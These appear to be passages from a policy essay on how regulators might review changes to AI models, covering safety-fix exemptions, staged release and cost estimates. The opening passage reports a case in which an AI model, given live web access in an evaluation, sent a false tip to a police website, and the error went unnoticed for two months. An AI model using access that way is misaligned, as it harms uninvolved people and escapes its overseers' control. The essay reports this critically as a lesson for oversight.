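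A review before release would not have prevented this incident, because Haiku 4.5 was already on the market. The problem was the model's access to a real police website. A reviewer who looked at the conditions of use as well as the model could have asked whether it needed that access. After the incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The harm was small, but two months is a long time for an error to go unreported. If detectives had believed the tip, they could have spent that time investigating an innocent person.

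The risk is greater when a new model can alter its developer's own systems, because the developer may have to trace a harmful change through everything the model has touched. The longer the change goes unnoticed, the less of its harm the developer can prevent.

Requiring acceptance before any internal use would be impractical, because the developer has to run a model to find out what it does. It would make more sense to let the developer test the model in isolation without permission, and to require notice or acceptance before the model gets access to live company systems. That would still slow the developer's research, so the delay would have to be short or apply only to the most powerful kinds of access.

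### When the waiting change is a safety fix

The delays discussed so far postpone the benefits of a better product. Delaying a safety fix also prolongs the harm it is meant to stop.

Suppose a gap in a model's filter causes expected harm of $5 million a day. The developer has a fix, but there is a 2% chance that it would cause a different problem and a $1 billion loss. If a review would catch half of such problems, and later correction would avert half the loss, the review is worth $5 million. A 30-day wait for the review would cost $150 million, and even a one-day wait would cost as much as the review is worth.

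FDA already lets drug makers strengthen warnings before it approves the change. It has a similar category for high-risk devices, called *special* supplements, which covers changes such as safer labelling. Dubin and colleagues counted 354 of these, about 3% of the total. An AI rule could likewise let a developer tighten a filter at once and notify the regulator afterwards.

It is not always obvious whether a change is really a safety fix. Boeing strengthened the flight-control software on the 737 MAX to correct a handling problem, but the change made the aircraft more dangerous. A developer might also put an urgent fix into the same update as a much more capable model. Waiting for a review would then leave customers exposed. The regulator could require the developer to release the fix separately where possible. If the model is hosted, the developer should also keep the previous version ready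 in case the fix makes things worse.

The exemption would be much less useful for published weights. A developer can release a fix immediately, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to install it.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also limit the harm by starting with a small group of customers. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

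The model discussed earlier has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion loss, half of which later correction would avert. Releasing it to everyone at once therefore carries an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose the developer first gives it to 10% of its customers for 30 days, and the expected loss in that group is $10 million. If the trial reveals enough to prevent 60% of the remaining $90 million, the total expected loss falls from $100 million to $46 million.

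The other customers still have to wait. But if the first group includes those who need the model most, such as companies defending hospitals against cyberattacks, it might receive half the value of early access. The delay would then cost $45 million, and the staged release would be worthwhile. A 30-day review with no early access would save $50 million but cost $90 million.

This depends on the first customers being similar enough to the later ones. Trusted companies can discover that a model makes mistakes or exceeds its permissions, but their use is unlikely to show what a criminal would do with it. Restricting access to a small group may not limit the loss much if one person with access could cause a catastrophe. A month is also too short to reveal slow problems, such as a heart lead that tends to break after two years.

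Staged release is compatible with each of the three positions on regulating changes. Under accept first, the developer would need the regulator's agreement before each expansion. Under notify or record, it would report the trial's results and decide for itself whether to continue. Under sorting by risk, it could expand a hosted release after giving notice, as long as it could still withdraw the model in time to prevent most of the harm, but it would need acceptance before publishing the weights.
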